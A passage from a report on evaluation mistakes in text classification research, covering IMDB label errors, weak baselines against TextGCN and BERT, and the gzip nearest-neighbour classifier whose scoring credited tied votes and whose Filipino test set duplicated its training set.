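The 2.9% figure counts 725 reviews, but a majority of workers agreed that the opposite label was right for only 173 of them. The other 552 had no majority for any answer. Chong, Hong and Manning (2022), in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*, noticed that some workers had spent implausibly little time on the texts, and had the same 1,310 reviews judged again under stricter conditions. Agreement between workers rose considerably. This time the label was clearly wrong for 183 reviews, 358 had no majority, and 769 were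 fine. One review labelled positive calls the film a disappointment with horrible content, and one labelled negative recommends the film.

On the stricter count, a perfect reader would score higher, at about 98.6%, if it lost all 183 clearly wrong labels and half of the 358 disputed ones, making 362 "mistakes". A true accuracy of 97.42% would therefore have been possible, but only for an extremely good classifier. It could have made only about 283 mistakes on the other 24,459 reviews, an error rate of 1.2%. The same calculation for the corrected score gives about 5%. The label errors made the record implausible but could not disprove it.

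Wrong labels do not necessarily change how models rank. Northcutt and colleagues found that the order of models on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 stayed the same after they corrected or removed the wrong labels. They warned that the order could change if a larger share of the labels were wrong, because larger models were more likely to reproduce the errors.

### How the errors came to light

Mikolov, one of the inventors of Paragraph Vector, reran the method with new co-authors. They had a reason to get it working because they needed it for their ensemble, and Le could tell them which setting to change. An outside team that got 89.3% might have blamed its own implementation. Mesnil and colleagues could connect the missing 3 points to the unshuffled data because they had also reproduced the published number.

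The mistake behind the 97.42% record could be traced because Thongtan and Phienthrakul had released the code for all their experiments. It was in a step they had no reason to describe in the paper, which says only that they joined the two sets of features. Someone who reimplemented the method from that description would have matched the reviews correctly and scored close to 93.7%, with no way to tell where the difference came from. Rerunning the released code without reading it would have given 97.42% again.

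Bingyu and Arefyev investigated because the gain was unusually large. When Li and colleagues added NB-SVM-style weights to their review vectors, accuracy rose from 92.14% to 92.91%, and they listed a neural network that gained 0.4 points from the same addition. Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported a gain of 4.3 points for the cosine vectors. They also reported 96.95% for DV-ngram with the same addition, although Li and colleagues had published 92.91% for essentially the same ensemble four years earlier. The 2019 comparison could have exposed the problem, but its table includes only the score of DV-ngram alone.

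## Five small datasets: graph networks, bag-of-words and under-tuned BERT

Both IMDB records came from mistakes in running the new method. Few people dispute the scores of graph neural networks for text, but researchers compared them with weak baselines. Some used logistic regression at default settings or badly trained copies of BERT, and others included no pretrained model at all.

This work uses five datasets with fixed splits: 20 Newsgroups, R8, R52, Ohsumed and MR. Yao and colleagues used them in 2019 to test their graph network, TextGCN, and many later papers kept the same splits.

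### How TextGCN works

A graph here is a set of points, called nodes, joined by weighted links, called edges. TextGCN turns a whole dataset into one graph, with a node for every text and every word. The Ohsumed graph has 7,400 nodes for medical abstracts and 14,157 for words.

1. An edge joins each text to every word in it. Its weight is the word's TF-IDF score: the number of times the word occurs in the text, multiplied by the logarithm of the total number of texts divided by the number that contain the word. If a word occurs three times in an abstract and appears in 74 of the 7,400 abstracts, the weight is 3 × log(100), or about 13.8. A word that appears in nearly every abstract gets a weight near zero.
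2. An edge joins two words if they occur close together more often than chance would predict. The program slides a window of 20 words over all the texts and computes the pointwise mutual information, PMI = log[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))]. Here p(i) is the share of windows that contain word i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both words. If "heart" is in 1% of windows, "valve" in 0.2% and both in 0.04%, the ratio is 20 and the weight is about 3.0. The program drops pairs with a PMI of zero or less.
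3. Every node also has an edge to itself with a weight of 1. No edge joins two different texts.
4. A two-layer network passes information along the edges. Let A be the table of all edge weights, and Ã the same table rescaled so that nodes with many heavy edges do not dominate. The network computes Z = softmax(Ã ReLU(Ã W₀) W₁). W₀ holds 200 adjustable numbers for every node, and W₁ turns 200 numbers into one score per class. Multiplying by Ã replaces each node's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and its neighbours' numbers. ReLU sets negative values to zero, and softmax converts the class scores into probabilities.
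5. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ to make the right class more probable for each labelled training text.

The network multiplies by Ã twice, so information can travel two steps, from one text to a word and then to another text. If many training abstracts on heart disease contain "stenosis", that word's vector shifts towards the heart disease class, and so does the vector of any other abstract that contains the word.

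### Test texts inside the training graph

The graph also includes the test texts, which make up more than half of the abstracts in Ohsumed. Training never uses their labels, but their words count towards the TF-IDF and PMI weights. Training also adjusts each test text's row in W₀, because the words it shares with training texts pass that row's values on to the training texts.

Researchers call this setting transductive. In the inductive setting, the test texts are unavailable until the model is finished. Transductive training is not leakage in the sense used here, since it reveals nothing about the test labels. It suits an archivist who labels part of a closed collection and wants the rest labelled automatically, but not an email filter, which has to classify messages written after training ends. TextGCN would have to rebuild its graph and train again for each new batch of texts, which Yao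 and colleagues called a major limitation of their study.

Ragesh, Sellamanickam and colleagues (2020), in *HeteGCN*, measured how much TextGCN gains from the test texts by training it with and without them. They did the same with logistic regression on TF-IDF scores, where the test texts counted only towards the word weights.

| Dataset | Test texts as share of all texts | TextGCN with test texts | TextGCN without | Logistic regression with test texts | Logistic regression without |
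|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 40% | 85.86 | 80.88 | 84.76 | 83.70 |
| R8 | 29% | 96.65 | 94.00 | 97.26 | 93.33 |
| R52 | 28% | 93.80 | 89.39 | 93.38 | 90.65 |
| Ohsumed | 55% | 68.11 | 56.32 | 65.87 | 61.14 |
| MR | 33% | 77.03 | 74.60 | 77.01 | 76.28 |

TextGCN lost between 2.4 and 11.8 points without the test texts in its graph. It lost most on the two datasets where those texts make up the largest share of the graph. In the inductive setting, logistic regression beat it on all five datasets except R8.

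Even the R8 result is doubtful. Logistic regression lost 3.9 points there, although only the word weighting changed. In a later experiment, a support vector machine (SVM) that used the same kind of input and had no access to the test texts scored 97.49 on R8. The inductive logistic regression was therefore probably a poor run, and TextGCN's only win may be due to a weak baseline.

The comparison is also somewhat unfair to TextGCN. To classify a new text, Ragesh and colleagues added up the learned first-layer vectors of its words, which they noted does not make TextGCN strictly inductive. During training, a text's representation also includes a contribution from its own row in W₀, which a new text does not have. The 56.32 on Ohsumed shows how poorly TextGCN handles new texts, but a graph network designed for them could do better.

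Their own model, HeteGCN, is one such network. Its first layer uses only the edges between words and its second layer only the edges between words and texts, so it has no trainable parameters for individual texts. It scored 63.79 on Ohsumed without the test texts, 4.3 points less than with them, and lost at most 2.6 points on any other dataset. The survey *Graph Neural Networks for Text Classification* (2023) describes other inductive successors, including InducT-GCN, which is based directly on TextGCN. InducT-GCN reached 96.53 on R8 and 93.23 on R52, 2.5 and 3.8 points above the adapted TextGCN.

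### Logistic regression at default settings

The test texts explain only part of TextGCN's original lead. Yao and colleagues tuned TextGCN's learning rate and other settings, but ran the baselines with the default settings from the original papers or programs. Their logistic regression baseline scored 54.66 on Ohsumed, 13.7 points below TextGCN's 68.36.

Ragesh and colleagues tuned logistic regression's regularisation constant, which limits the size of the word weights, by trying powers of ten from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵ and choosing the best on a validation set. In the transductive setting, this raised logistic regression's score on Ohsumed to 65.87. They also tuned TextGCN, which scored 68.11, so its lead shrank to 2.2 points. On MR, TextGCN's lead fell from 2.2 points to 0.02, and on R8 it went from 3.3 points ahead to 0.6 behind.

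Most of the 13.7 points therefore came from the baseline. Some may have come from using the test texts to compute logistic regression's word weights, but that makes the comparison with a transductive method fairer.

### A review with one set of rules

Scherp and colleagues built the most complete comparison on these datasets. Their review, first posted in 2022 as an extension of a conference paper, now covers work up to May 2026. They took most scores from other papers and ran new experiments where published scores were missing or inconsistent.

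The rules for including a published score resemble Sebastiani's conditions for comparing results on Reuters. The review excludes papers that

- tested only on other datasets,
- changed the number of classes,
- used a different split, or did not say clearly which split they used,
- trained on fewer examples, or
- reported a different measure.

These rules excluded some high scores. Two neural networks had scored 96.5 on 20 Newsgroups, far above any result in the review, but they used a version with four classes instead of twenty. Another model scored 83.8 on MR, but on a different split.

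The comparison is inductive. For their own experiments, Scherp and colleagues trained each neural model five times with different random starting weights and reported the mean and standard deviation. For scores from other papers, they reported the spread if the paper gave one. The table shows some of the results.

| Method | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextGCN, adapted to new texts | 80.88 | 94.00 | 89.39 | 56.32 | 74.60 |
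| Logistic regression | 83.70 | 93.33 | 90.65 | 61.14 | 76.28 |
| SVM on sequences of up to three words | 83.39 | 97.21 | 93.85 | 69.30 | 77.35 |
| Wide MLP | 84.20 | 97.08 | 93.67 | 66.06 | 76.32 |
| TextSSL (graph network) | 85.26 | 97.81 | 95.48 | 70.59 | 79.74 |
| BERT-base | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| DeBERTa-base | 87.60 | 98.30 | 97.10 | 75.94 | 89.98 |

The SVM, which Scherp and colleagues ran at default settings, beats the adapted TextGCN on every dataset, by 13 points on Ohsumed. Compared with the scores that Yao and colleagues published for TextGCN with the test texts in the graph, the SVM is 3 points behind on 20 Newsgroups and 0.1 to 0.9 points ahead on R8, R52, Ohsumed and MR. Those leads are too small to rank the two methods on test sets of this size.

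The wide MLP comes from Galke and Scherp's *Bag-of-Words vs. Graph vs. Sequence in Text Classification* (2021). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple kind of neural network. This one takes the TF-IDF scores of a text's words, passes them through a single layer of 1,024 units, and outputs a score for each class. Galke and Scherp trained it for 100 passes over the training data with a standard learning rate, and randomly switched off half of the units at each step to limit memorisation of that data. They found that recent papers had largely omitted such networks as baselines.

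Some graph networks do beat these simple methods. TextSSL, the best in the review without a pretrained language model, beats the SVM on all five datasets, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. HeteGCN beats the wide MLP by 0.4 points on 20 Newsgroups. However, these gains are much smaller than the original TextGCN paper suggested, and all of these models trail BERT.

BERT is a network that Google pretrained on a large body of text to predict missing words. Researchers fine-tune it by training it further on labelled texts. DeBERTa is a later variant that represents a word's content separately from its position. In 2021, Galke and Scherp reported finding no published scores for such models on the datasets used in the graph papers, although BERT had been available since late 2018. When they ran BERT themselves, it beat every graph model in their table on 20 Newsgroups, R52, Ohsumed and MR if the test texts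 were withheld during training.

BERT's advantage depends on the task. On MR it leads the bag-of-words methods by about 9 points, because the sentiment of a sentence often depends on word order. To test this, Galke and Scherp fine-tuned BERT without information about word positions. Its score fell from 86.61 to 80.35 on MR and by 0.6 points on R8. On R8, all the methods in the table from the SVM to DeBERTa score between 97.08 and 98.30, a difference of 27 of the 2,189 test stories.

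### One model, many published scores

A paper that includes BERT as a baseline can still run it badly. Scherp and colleagues collected the very different scores that papers had reported for the same BERT model on the same datasets, and added two runs of their own with different learning rates. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the model's weights. If it is too high, fine-tuning can destroy what the model learned in pretraining, and if it is too low, the model barely adapts to the task.

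| Learning rate | Run by | 20 Newsgroups | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Scherp and colleagues | 87.21 | 98.03 | 96.17 | 71.46 | 86.61 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | another team | – | – | 95.55 | 65.71 | – |
| 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Scherp and colleagues | 87.31 | 98.19 | 97.13 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | another team, special preprocessing | 85.20 | 97.73 | 96.22 | 70.53 | 85.71 |
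| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | another team | 84.54 | 97.26 | 96.26 | 68.74 | 85.88 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁵ | another team | 85.3 | 97.8 | 96.4 | 70.5 | 85.7 |
| not given | another team, special preprocessing | – | 96.78 | 91.35 | 60.46 | 76.13 |
| not given | another team | – | 98.2 | – | – | 85.7 |
| not given | another team | 83.1 | – | – | – | – |

The scores on Ohsumed range from 60.46 to 73.54, and those on MR from 76.13 to 86.86. Both of the lowest scores come from the same paper, which did not report its learning rate and preprocessed the texts in its own way. Without that paper, the MR scores are all within 1.2 points of one another, but the Ohsumed scores still differ by almost 8 points.

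Chance in training is too small to explain the spread in scores. In the review's own BERT experiments on Ohsumed, the standard deviation over five runs was at most 0.54 points. The learning rate explains some of the spread, since lowering it from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ raised the Ohsumed score by 2.1 points. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, gained 2.6 points on Ohsumed when Scherp and colleagues lowered its learning rate by only a tenth.

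Two teams trained BERT with the same learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and got Ohsumed scores of 71.46 and 65.71. With RoBERTa, two teams that both used 4 × 10⁻⁵ got 75.08 and 70.7. Other settings must matter too, such as the number of epochs, the batch size, or the text preprocessing. Readers cannot judge a paper's baseline from the learning rate alone.

### A new method that beats the weak BERT and loses to the tuned one

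The lowest BERT scores come from a 2023 paper by Yin and colleagues on GLTC, a graph-based method. The paper reports scores for both methods on four of the datasets.

| | R8 | R52 | Ohsumed | MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLTC | 98.17 | 95.77 | 71.82 | 80.29 |
| BERT-base as Yin and colleagues ran it | 96.78 | 91.35 | 60.46 | 76.13 |
| GLTC's lead | +1.39 | +4.42 | +11.36 | +4.16 |
| BERT-base at 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 98.19 | 97.13 | 73.54 | 86.86 |
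| GLTC's lead | −0.02 | −1.36 | −1.72 | −6.57 |

In the original paper, GLTC wins on all four datasets. Against the tuned BERT, it ties on R8 and loses on the other three. The weak baseline made the original ranking wrong but did not affect GLTC's own scores.

The baseline's scores were suspiciously low. Its MR score of 76.13 was below that of the SVM, which cannot use word order beyond three words, and 4.2 points below that of Galke and Scherp's BERT without word positions. That model also beat the unmodified BERT of Yin and colleagues on the other three datasets. Scherp and colleagues suspect poorly chosen hyperparameters, such as too high a learning rate, but the missing details make this impossible to confirm.

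### Which data the review tuned on

The tuned BERT might also have an unfair advantage. Scherp and colleagues chose its settings by hand, trying learning rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batch sizes (the number of texts per training step) from 4 to 128. For datasets where a text can have several labels, they set aside a random fifth of the training texts as a validation set, but they do not state which texts they used to compare settings on the five datasets here. If they used the test texts, the scores of the winning settings are somewhat too high.

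The effect would probably be small. A 73% accuracy on Ohsumed's 4,043 test texts has a standard error of 0.7 points, so picking the best of five equally good settings on those texts would inflate the score by about 0.8 points at most. Published BERT scores vary far more, over a range of 13 points. The review also used one learning rate per model for all five datasets, which made a lucky choice on any one of them less likely.

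The learning-rate search could still matter for close comparisons. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, the rate from Galke and Scherp's earlier paper, BERT scored 71.46 on Ohsumed and 96.17 on R52. That puts GLTC 0.4 points ahead on Ohsumed and 0.4 behind on R52, effectively a tie on both. On MR, GLTC trails BERT by more than 6 points regardless of the search.

The review's main ranking uses this earlier run for BERT-base. The scores for RoBERTa and DeBERTa, however, come from the search.

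### Where graph networks still lead

The graph network MHGAT has the review's highest score on 20 Newsgroups, 92.68. The best transformer (the type of network that includes BERT) is a RoBERTa with extra information about keywords, which scored 90.32. DeBERTa is 5 points behind MHGAT. The standard error on this test set is about 0.3 points, so sampling error cannot explain MHGAT's lead.

MHGAT adds links to its graph to encode word positions, which most graph networks ignore. It may also benefit from reading the whole text. Posts in 20 Newsgroups average 551 word pieces, and many are much longer, but Galke and Scherp cut every text to 512 pieces because BERT cannot take more. But on the other four datasets, MHGAT is behind DeBERTa by 0.7 to 11.9 points.

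Scherp and colleagues could not check MHGAT's result because no source code was available and they could not reach its developers. Bingyu and Arefyev had the code when they investigated the 97.42% score on IMDB. Without code, researchers may be unable to tell whether an exceptional score on one dataset reflects a real strength on long texts or a mistake in the evaluation.

Graph networks built on pretrained language models are much stronger than the early ones. ConTextING, by Huang, Chen and Chen (2022), combines a graph network with BERT or RoBERTa. Its RoBERTa version scored 89.43 on MR, 12 points more than an inductive version of the graph network HyperGAT. Most of this gain comes from RoBERTa, which scored 87.08 by itself in the same paper. Adding the graph improved RoBERTa on all five datasets, by 0.8 to 2.7 points.

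The learning rate matters here too. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa at 1 × 10⁻⁵, while Scherp and colleagues used 4 × 10⁻⁵ and got higher scores on every dataset. ConTextING trails this better-tuned RoBERTa by 2.6 points on Ohsumed, 1.8 on 20 Newsgroups and 0.7 on R52, is roughly level on R8, and leads by 0.7 on MR. Adding a graph to the better-tuned RoBERTa might still gain another point or two, but the review did not test that combination.

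Graph networks may also be useful when labels are scarce. With labels for only 1% to 20% of the training texts, HeteGCN beat TextGCN and several other methods by 2 to 8 points in most of the tests by Ragesh and colleagues. Their comparison did not include a pretrained language model, so it does not show whether a graph network is the best choice when labels are scarce.

### Longer texts and other datasets

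The five datasets are a narrow basis for judging a family of methods. In *Connecting the Dots*, Bugueño and de Melo (2023) tested graph networks on five other datasets, of which only IMDB appears elsewhere in this report's cases. They made a separate graph for each text, so the method is inductive, and averaged every score over ten runs. They also tested BERT and Longformer, a similar model that accepts longer texts.

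| Dataset | Average length in words | Test texts | Bag-of-words MLP | BERT | Longformer | Best graph network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| App Reviews | 14 | 3,000 | 64.7 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| DBpedia | 51 | 3,000 | 91.5 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| IMDB | 283 | 3,000 | 83.7 | 88.4 | 90.5 | 87.9 |
| BBC News | 438 | 445 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.2 | 98.0 |
| Hyperpartisan News | 912 | 129 | 75.6 | 72.6 | 77.2 | 79.1 |

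Bugueño and de Melo conclude in their abstract that graphs are especially useful for long documents, where they outperform transformers. A review by Scherp and colleagues cites the study as confirmation that graph networks did not beat a fine-tuned BERT on most datasets. By accuracy, the best graph network beats BERT on three of the five datasets. The review's summary is correct for macro-F1, because BERT overtakes the graph networks on App Reviews, where the classes are very unequal in size.

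The case for graph networks on long documents rests mainly on Hyperpartisan News, which has 645 articles labelled by whether they are blindly loyal to one political side. With 129 test articles, the standard error of a score near 79% is 3.6 points. The graph network beats Longformer by 1.9 points, or between two and three articles.

The 79.1 is also the highest score among the 96 combinations of graph type, word vectors and network size that the paper's appendix lists for this dataset. The same figure appears in the final comparison, so the choice of combination seems to have depended on the reported scores. On a test set this small, that selection alone could produce a lead of 1.9 points.

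Bugueño and de Melo also handicapped BERT by fine-tuning it at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate Scherp and colleagues considered. For Hyperpartisan News, Bugueño and de Melo had about 464 training articles after setting some aside for validation. In batches of 32, that makes 15 steps per pass and at most 150 in the ten passes they allowed. BERT can hardly have adapted to the task in so few small steps. The two also remark that the transformers often had difficulty converging on short texts, which is another symptom of too low a rate.

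The study does make a good case for the efficiency of graph networks. The best graph network for DBpedia has about 50,000 adjustable parameters, compared with BERT's 108 million. It ran almost six times as fast as BERT and scored 0.8 points lower.

### How weak baselines persist

Researchers had already warned about weak baselines. The review's title, *Are We Really Making Much Progress in Text Classification?*, repeats a question that Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach asked in 2019 about neural recommender systems, which suggest products or films. According to Scherp and colleagues, that study reached worrying conclusions, as did a similar one on graph networks for data with several kinds of nodes. In text classification, *Baseline Needs More Love*, by Shen and colleagues, had shown in 2018 that averaging or otherwise pooling word vectors could rival more complicated networks. Yao and colleagues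 included this method, SWEM, in their comparison, and it was TextGCN's closest competitor on 20 Newsgroups, 1.2 points behind.

Scherp and colleagues use the term "baseline nerfing" for running a rival method badly, and note that it may be accidental. Researchers usually spend far more time on their own method than on the baselines, which can create a gap in scores. The review also criticises the habit of leaving BERT out once a paper has reported a small gain over it, so that later papers compare their results only with that paper's. If the first BERT score was too low, readers of the later papers have no way to notice.

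Copying scores from earlier papers spreads the problem further, including to the review itself. The review credits its scores for SWEM, the simple linear classifier fastText and a pretrained LSTM (an older type of network that reads words in order) to a 2020 paper on HyperGAT. But they match the 2019 table by Yao and colleagues to the last digit, including the standard deviations. That table used default settings for its baselines, so fastText's 57.70 on Ohsumed is probably too low as well. It is nearly 10 points below the review's own SVM on single words, which is also a linear classifier.

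## Gzip as a classifier: tie-breaking and a duplicated test set

Most of the graph-network papers reported sound scores for their own methods and poor ones for their rivals. By contrast, a much simpler gzip-based classifier from 2023 had its own accuracy overstated by about 9 points on average, because the scoring program used the correct labels to break ties.

In *“Low-Resource” Text Classification*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2023) used gzip, a common file-compression program, to compare texts. Their method needs no training, and their code for it is 14 lines long. They reported that it beat BERT on five datasets.

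### Measuring distance by compression

When a string in a file has already occurred within the last 32 kilobytes, gzip saves space by storing a short pointer to the earlier copy. Two texts that share many words therefore take up less space compressed together than separately.

Jiang and colleagues turned this into a number with an existing measure, the normalized compression distance. Let C(x) be the size of text x in bytes after compression, and C(xy) the size after joining x and y and compressing the result. Let s be the smaller of C(x) and C(y), and t the larger. Then

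NCD(x, y) = (C(xy) − s) / t.

The numerator is roughly how many extra bytes one text needs once the compressor has processed the other. Dividing by the larger size makes long and short texts comparable. The distance is near 0 for almost identical texts and near 1 for unrelated ones. The idea comes from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. No procedure can compute that length in general, so the method estimates it with gzip.

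Jiang gives an example in a later blog post, *gzip+kNN*. The text to classify is a sentence about a company's new flying microrobot. One training sentence is about a tiny flying robot and another is about a gold medal in swimming. Each training sentence compresses to 72 bytes. Compressed together with the microrobot sentence, the robot sentence gives 122 bytes and the swimming sentence 130. If the microrobot sentence compresses to 85 bytes by itself, its distance is (122 − 72)/85 = 0.59 to the robot sentence and (130 − 72)/85 = 0.68 to the swimming sentence. The robot sentence is closer, mainly because gzip can reuse strings such as "flying".

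The classifier is the k-nearest-neighbours method from the Reuters comparisons, using this distance to measure similarity. It predicts the most common label among the k closest training texts. Jiang and colleagues set k to 2 in every experiment.

### The claim against BERT

The gzip method was tested on twelve datasets. Seven were English, including 20 Newsgroups, Ohsumed, R8 and R52. The other five were in languages or spellings that BERT had not seen in pretraining: news in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili, short Filipino texts from a dataset about dengue fever (DengueFilipino), and Chinese news written in the Latin alphabet (SogouNews). On these five, gzip led BERT by 1.9 to 5.3 points. It also led a multilingual BERT pretrained on 104 languages.

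Opitz (2023) reports in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification* that the gzip paper's code repository collected more than 1,500 stars, a form of bookmark, within a few days, and that posts about the paper got several thousand likes on Twitter.

BERT was a reasonable baseline on the English datasets, scoring 74.1% on Ohsumed and 98.2% on R8, about the same as the tuned BERT in the review by Scherp and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues tuned their neural networks on test data, which they noted could only overestimate those networks' accuracy, so this mistake put gzip at a disadvantage. Some other baselines were very weak. Their fastText scored 21.8% on Ohsumed, compared with 57.7% in the table by Yao and colleagues. They ran logistic regression on word counts for the English datasets but left it out of the comparison on the other five.

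### Counting every tie as correct

With two neighbours, the classifier predicts their label if they agree, and the vote is tied if they differ. For example, the nearest neighbour of a headline about a chip maker's profits might be a business story and the next a technology story. A fair rule must break the tie without knowing the true label, such as by taking the nearer neighbour's label or tossing a coin.

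When a headline's two nearest neighbours had different labels, the evaluation code that Jiang and colleagues released counted the headline as correct if either label was the true one. This leaks the true label into the scoring, since nobody has that label when classifying new texts.

The programmer Ken Schutte described the problem in a blog post in July 2023. According to *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), a summary from the same month, he also found k = 2 an odd choice. If the two nearest neighbours' labels agree, the prediction is the same as with one neighbour. If they differ, the usual rule is to take the nearer neighbour's label, which again gives the same prediction.

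Counting ties as correct can raise accuracy a lot. If two classes are equally common and the two neighbours' labels are random, any fair rule gets 50%, but at least one neighbour has the right label 75% of the time. With four classes, the figures are 25% and 44%. Jiang says the team also counted ties as correct for two other nearest-neighbour baselines, which used pretrained word and sentence vectors. A third baseline, which compared texts only by length, seems to have been scored more strictly. It got 27.5% on AG News, a set of news stories in four classes, which is close to the 25% expected under a fair rule and far below 44%.

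The 14 lines of code printed in the paper predict a single label without using the correct answer, so they don't apply the generous tie-breaking rule. A reader who ran them would get lower scores than the paper reports.

Schutte then wrote a faster version of the method, *Reimplentation of npc_gzip of gzip + knn*, and computed both kinds of score. Accepting either neighbour's label exactly reproduced the published accuracy on AG News (93.7%) and several other datasets. With one neighbour, the AG News score was 87.6%, which moves gzip from third to eleventh among the fourteen methods in the original table.

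The size of the error varied by dataset, so subtracting a fixed amount from every published score would not correct them. Accepting either label added 13.7 points on YahooAnswers, where using one neighbour gave 48.5%, but 2.2 points on SogouNews, where using one neighbour gave 95.1%.

### A fair score from two unfair ones

Opitz calculated what the same two-neighbour classifier would score if it broke ties at random. Let A be the number of the n test texts for which both neighbours have the right label, and B the number for which exactly one does. The classifier gets the remaining texts wrong however it breaks ties.

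- The optimistic score counts every tie with a right label as correct: O = (A + B)/n.
- The pessimistic score counts every such tie as wrong: P = A/n.
- A coin toss wins half of these ties on average, so the expected score is (A + B/2)/n = (O + P)/2.

The fair score is therefore the mean of the optimistic and pessimistic scores, and it can be computed without breaking ties at random. Opitz computed it for seven datasets, along with the score for a single neighbour. The table also lists scores for Opitz's linear classifier on TF-IDF word weights, run at default settings, and the BERT scores from Jiang and colleagues. All figures are percentages.

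| Dataset | gzip, ties counted as correct | gzip, random ties | gzip, one neighbour | Linear bag-of-words | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 68.5 | 56.3 | 60.7 | 85.3 | 86.8 |
| Ohsumed | 48.4 | 33.1 | 36.2 | 68.1 | 74.1 |
| R8 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 97.4 | 98.2 |
| R52 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 85.1 | 94.9 | 96.0 |
| KinyarwandaNews | 89.1 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 88.9 | 83.8 |
| KirundiNews | 90.5 | 80.7 | 85.8 | 89.9 | 87.9 |
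| SwahiliNews | 92.7 | 84.2 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| Mean | 82.0 | 73.0 | 75.4 | 87.8 | 88.1 |

Gzip's mean score falls from 82.0% to 73.0%, which is 14.8 points below the linear classifier and 15.1 below BERT. The mean pessimistic score must be 64.0%, so the treatment of ties decided the outcome for 18% of the test texts. Using one neighbour works better than breaking ties at random because the nearer neighbour has the right label in about 63% of these ties.

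The correction also changes the ranking. Under the original scoring, gzip beats BERT on all three African-language datasets. When ties are broken at random, it loses on all three, and with one neighbour it matches BERT on Kinyarwanda and loses on the other two. The linear classifier beats the fairly scored gzip on every dataset, which is consistent with the strong bag-of-words results on the graph papers' datasets.

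These figures somewhat understate the general method's accuracy, because k = 2 is a poor setting. Schutte broke ties by dropping the farthest neighbour until one label led, and his accuracy on AG News rose from 87.6% with one neighbour to 89.1% with three and 89.8% with 35. The last figure is level with the logistic regression in the original paper and 4.6 points behind BERT.

One difference remains unexplained. Jiang and colleagues published 52.1% for Ohsumed, but Schutte got 48.1% and Opitz 48.4% while also counting ties as correct.

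### Test texts that were also training texts

Schutte's code also counts how many distinct test texts appear in the training set. The share is below 1% for most of the datasets but 100% for DengueFilipino.

The *Dataset Card for Dengue Dataset in Filipino* lists 4,015 training texts and 500 test texts, but Schutte found that the test set contained the same 4,015 texts as the training set. The cause was outside the paper's own code. A user called selfhwa reported the problem in *Test data split maybe wrong?* on Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset. A maintainer confirmed a bug in the script that loads the data and closed the report once it was fixed.

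The paper's DengueFilipino comparison tested every method on its own training texts, and most scored between 94.8% and 99.8%. The leak especially favours a nearest-neighbour method, which stores the training texts and finds the identical copy at a distance close to zero. Gzip scored 99.9% with one neighbour but 85.1% with two neighbours and ties broken at random, because the copy always has the right label while the second neighbour often has a different one. None of these scores measures how well a method classifies new Filipino texts, so Opitz left the dataset out of the averages.

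Of the 698 distinct test texts in KirundiNews, 631 (90.4%) are also in the training set, as are 23.8% of those in KinyarwandaNews. Yet gzip with one neighbour scores only 85.8% on KirundiNews, which suggests that some copies have conflicting labels. Opitz kept both datasets. Without KirundiNews, the mean for gzip with random tie-breaking would be 71.7%, and the means for the linear classifier and BERT would barely change (87.4% and 88.1%).

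Of the five reported wins over BERT, one was invalid and three disappeared with fair scoring. The fifth was on SogouNews, which Opitz did not test. Schutte got 95.1% on it using one neighbour, about the same as the 95.2% published for BERT and below the 95.7% of a much smaller network in the same table.

### Jiang's reply

Jiang answered the criticism in the blog post, and made three main points about the scoring.

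The paper had disclosed the rule in an appendix, which says of the nearest-neighbour methods that "we report the maximum possible accuracy getting from the experiments". The same sentence appears in the paper's preprint, *Less is More* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2022), so it had been public for seven months. But it does not mention ties, and a reader could easily take it to mean the best of several runs.

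Second, Jiang denied that the code computed "top-2 accuracy", which counts a prediction as correct if the true label is among the two best guesses. The code's score can differ from top-2 accuracy when k is larger than 2. For example, if two of three neighbours are technology stories and the third is a sports story, the code marks a sports text as wrong because there is no tie. Jiang agreed that with k = 2, the code gives the same number as checking whether either neighbour has the right label. The paper used k = 2 throughout, so the distinction does not affect any published score.

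Third, Jiang explained the choice as a way to get stable results. A rule of thumb sets k near the square root of the number of training examples, and for the experiments with five examples per class, √5 is about 2. Random tie-breaking would have added noise, and Jiang estimated that averaging it out would have taken 425 runs instead of 85. But the formula above gives the expected score exactly, without extra runs. Schutte's code does the same for any k by crediting each tie that includes the right label with one divided by the number of tied labels.

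Jiang accepted that comparing only the upper bound with other methods was unfair, said it was a mistake to leave out the random and minimum scores, and added results with ties broken at random. Jiang reported that, on the full datasets, gzip was then best only on SogouNews, competitive on Kinyarwanda and Swahili, and poor on Kirundi and the corrected DengueFilipino. Jiang also called the method "overhyped" but defended the theory behind it.

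### Five labelled examples per class

Jiang still recommended gzip for cases with few labelled texts and no suitable pretrained model. Opitz also tested gzip with few labels, using five training texts per class and averaging over five runs. The table gives these results next to the published ones. The word-overlap method is also a nearest-neighbour classifier, but its distance is one minus the share of words that two texts have in common, ignoring words of three letters or fewer.

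| Dataset | gzip as published | gzip, one neighbour | Word overlap, one neighbour | Linear bag-of-words | BERT | Multilingual BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KinyarwandaNews | 45.8 | 34.0 | 34.5 | 46.1 | 24.0 | 22.9 |
| KirundiNews | 54.1 | 35.0 | 45.1 | 59.6 | 38.6 | 32.4 |
| DengueFilipino | 65.2 | 45.6 | 67.3 | 61.9 | 40.9 | 46.5 |
| SwahiliNews | 62.7 | 42.6 | 53.8 | 63.9 | 39.6 | 55.8 |

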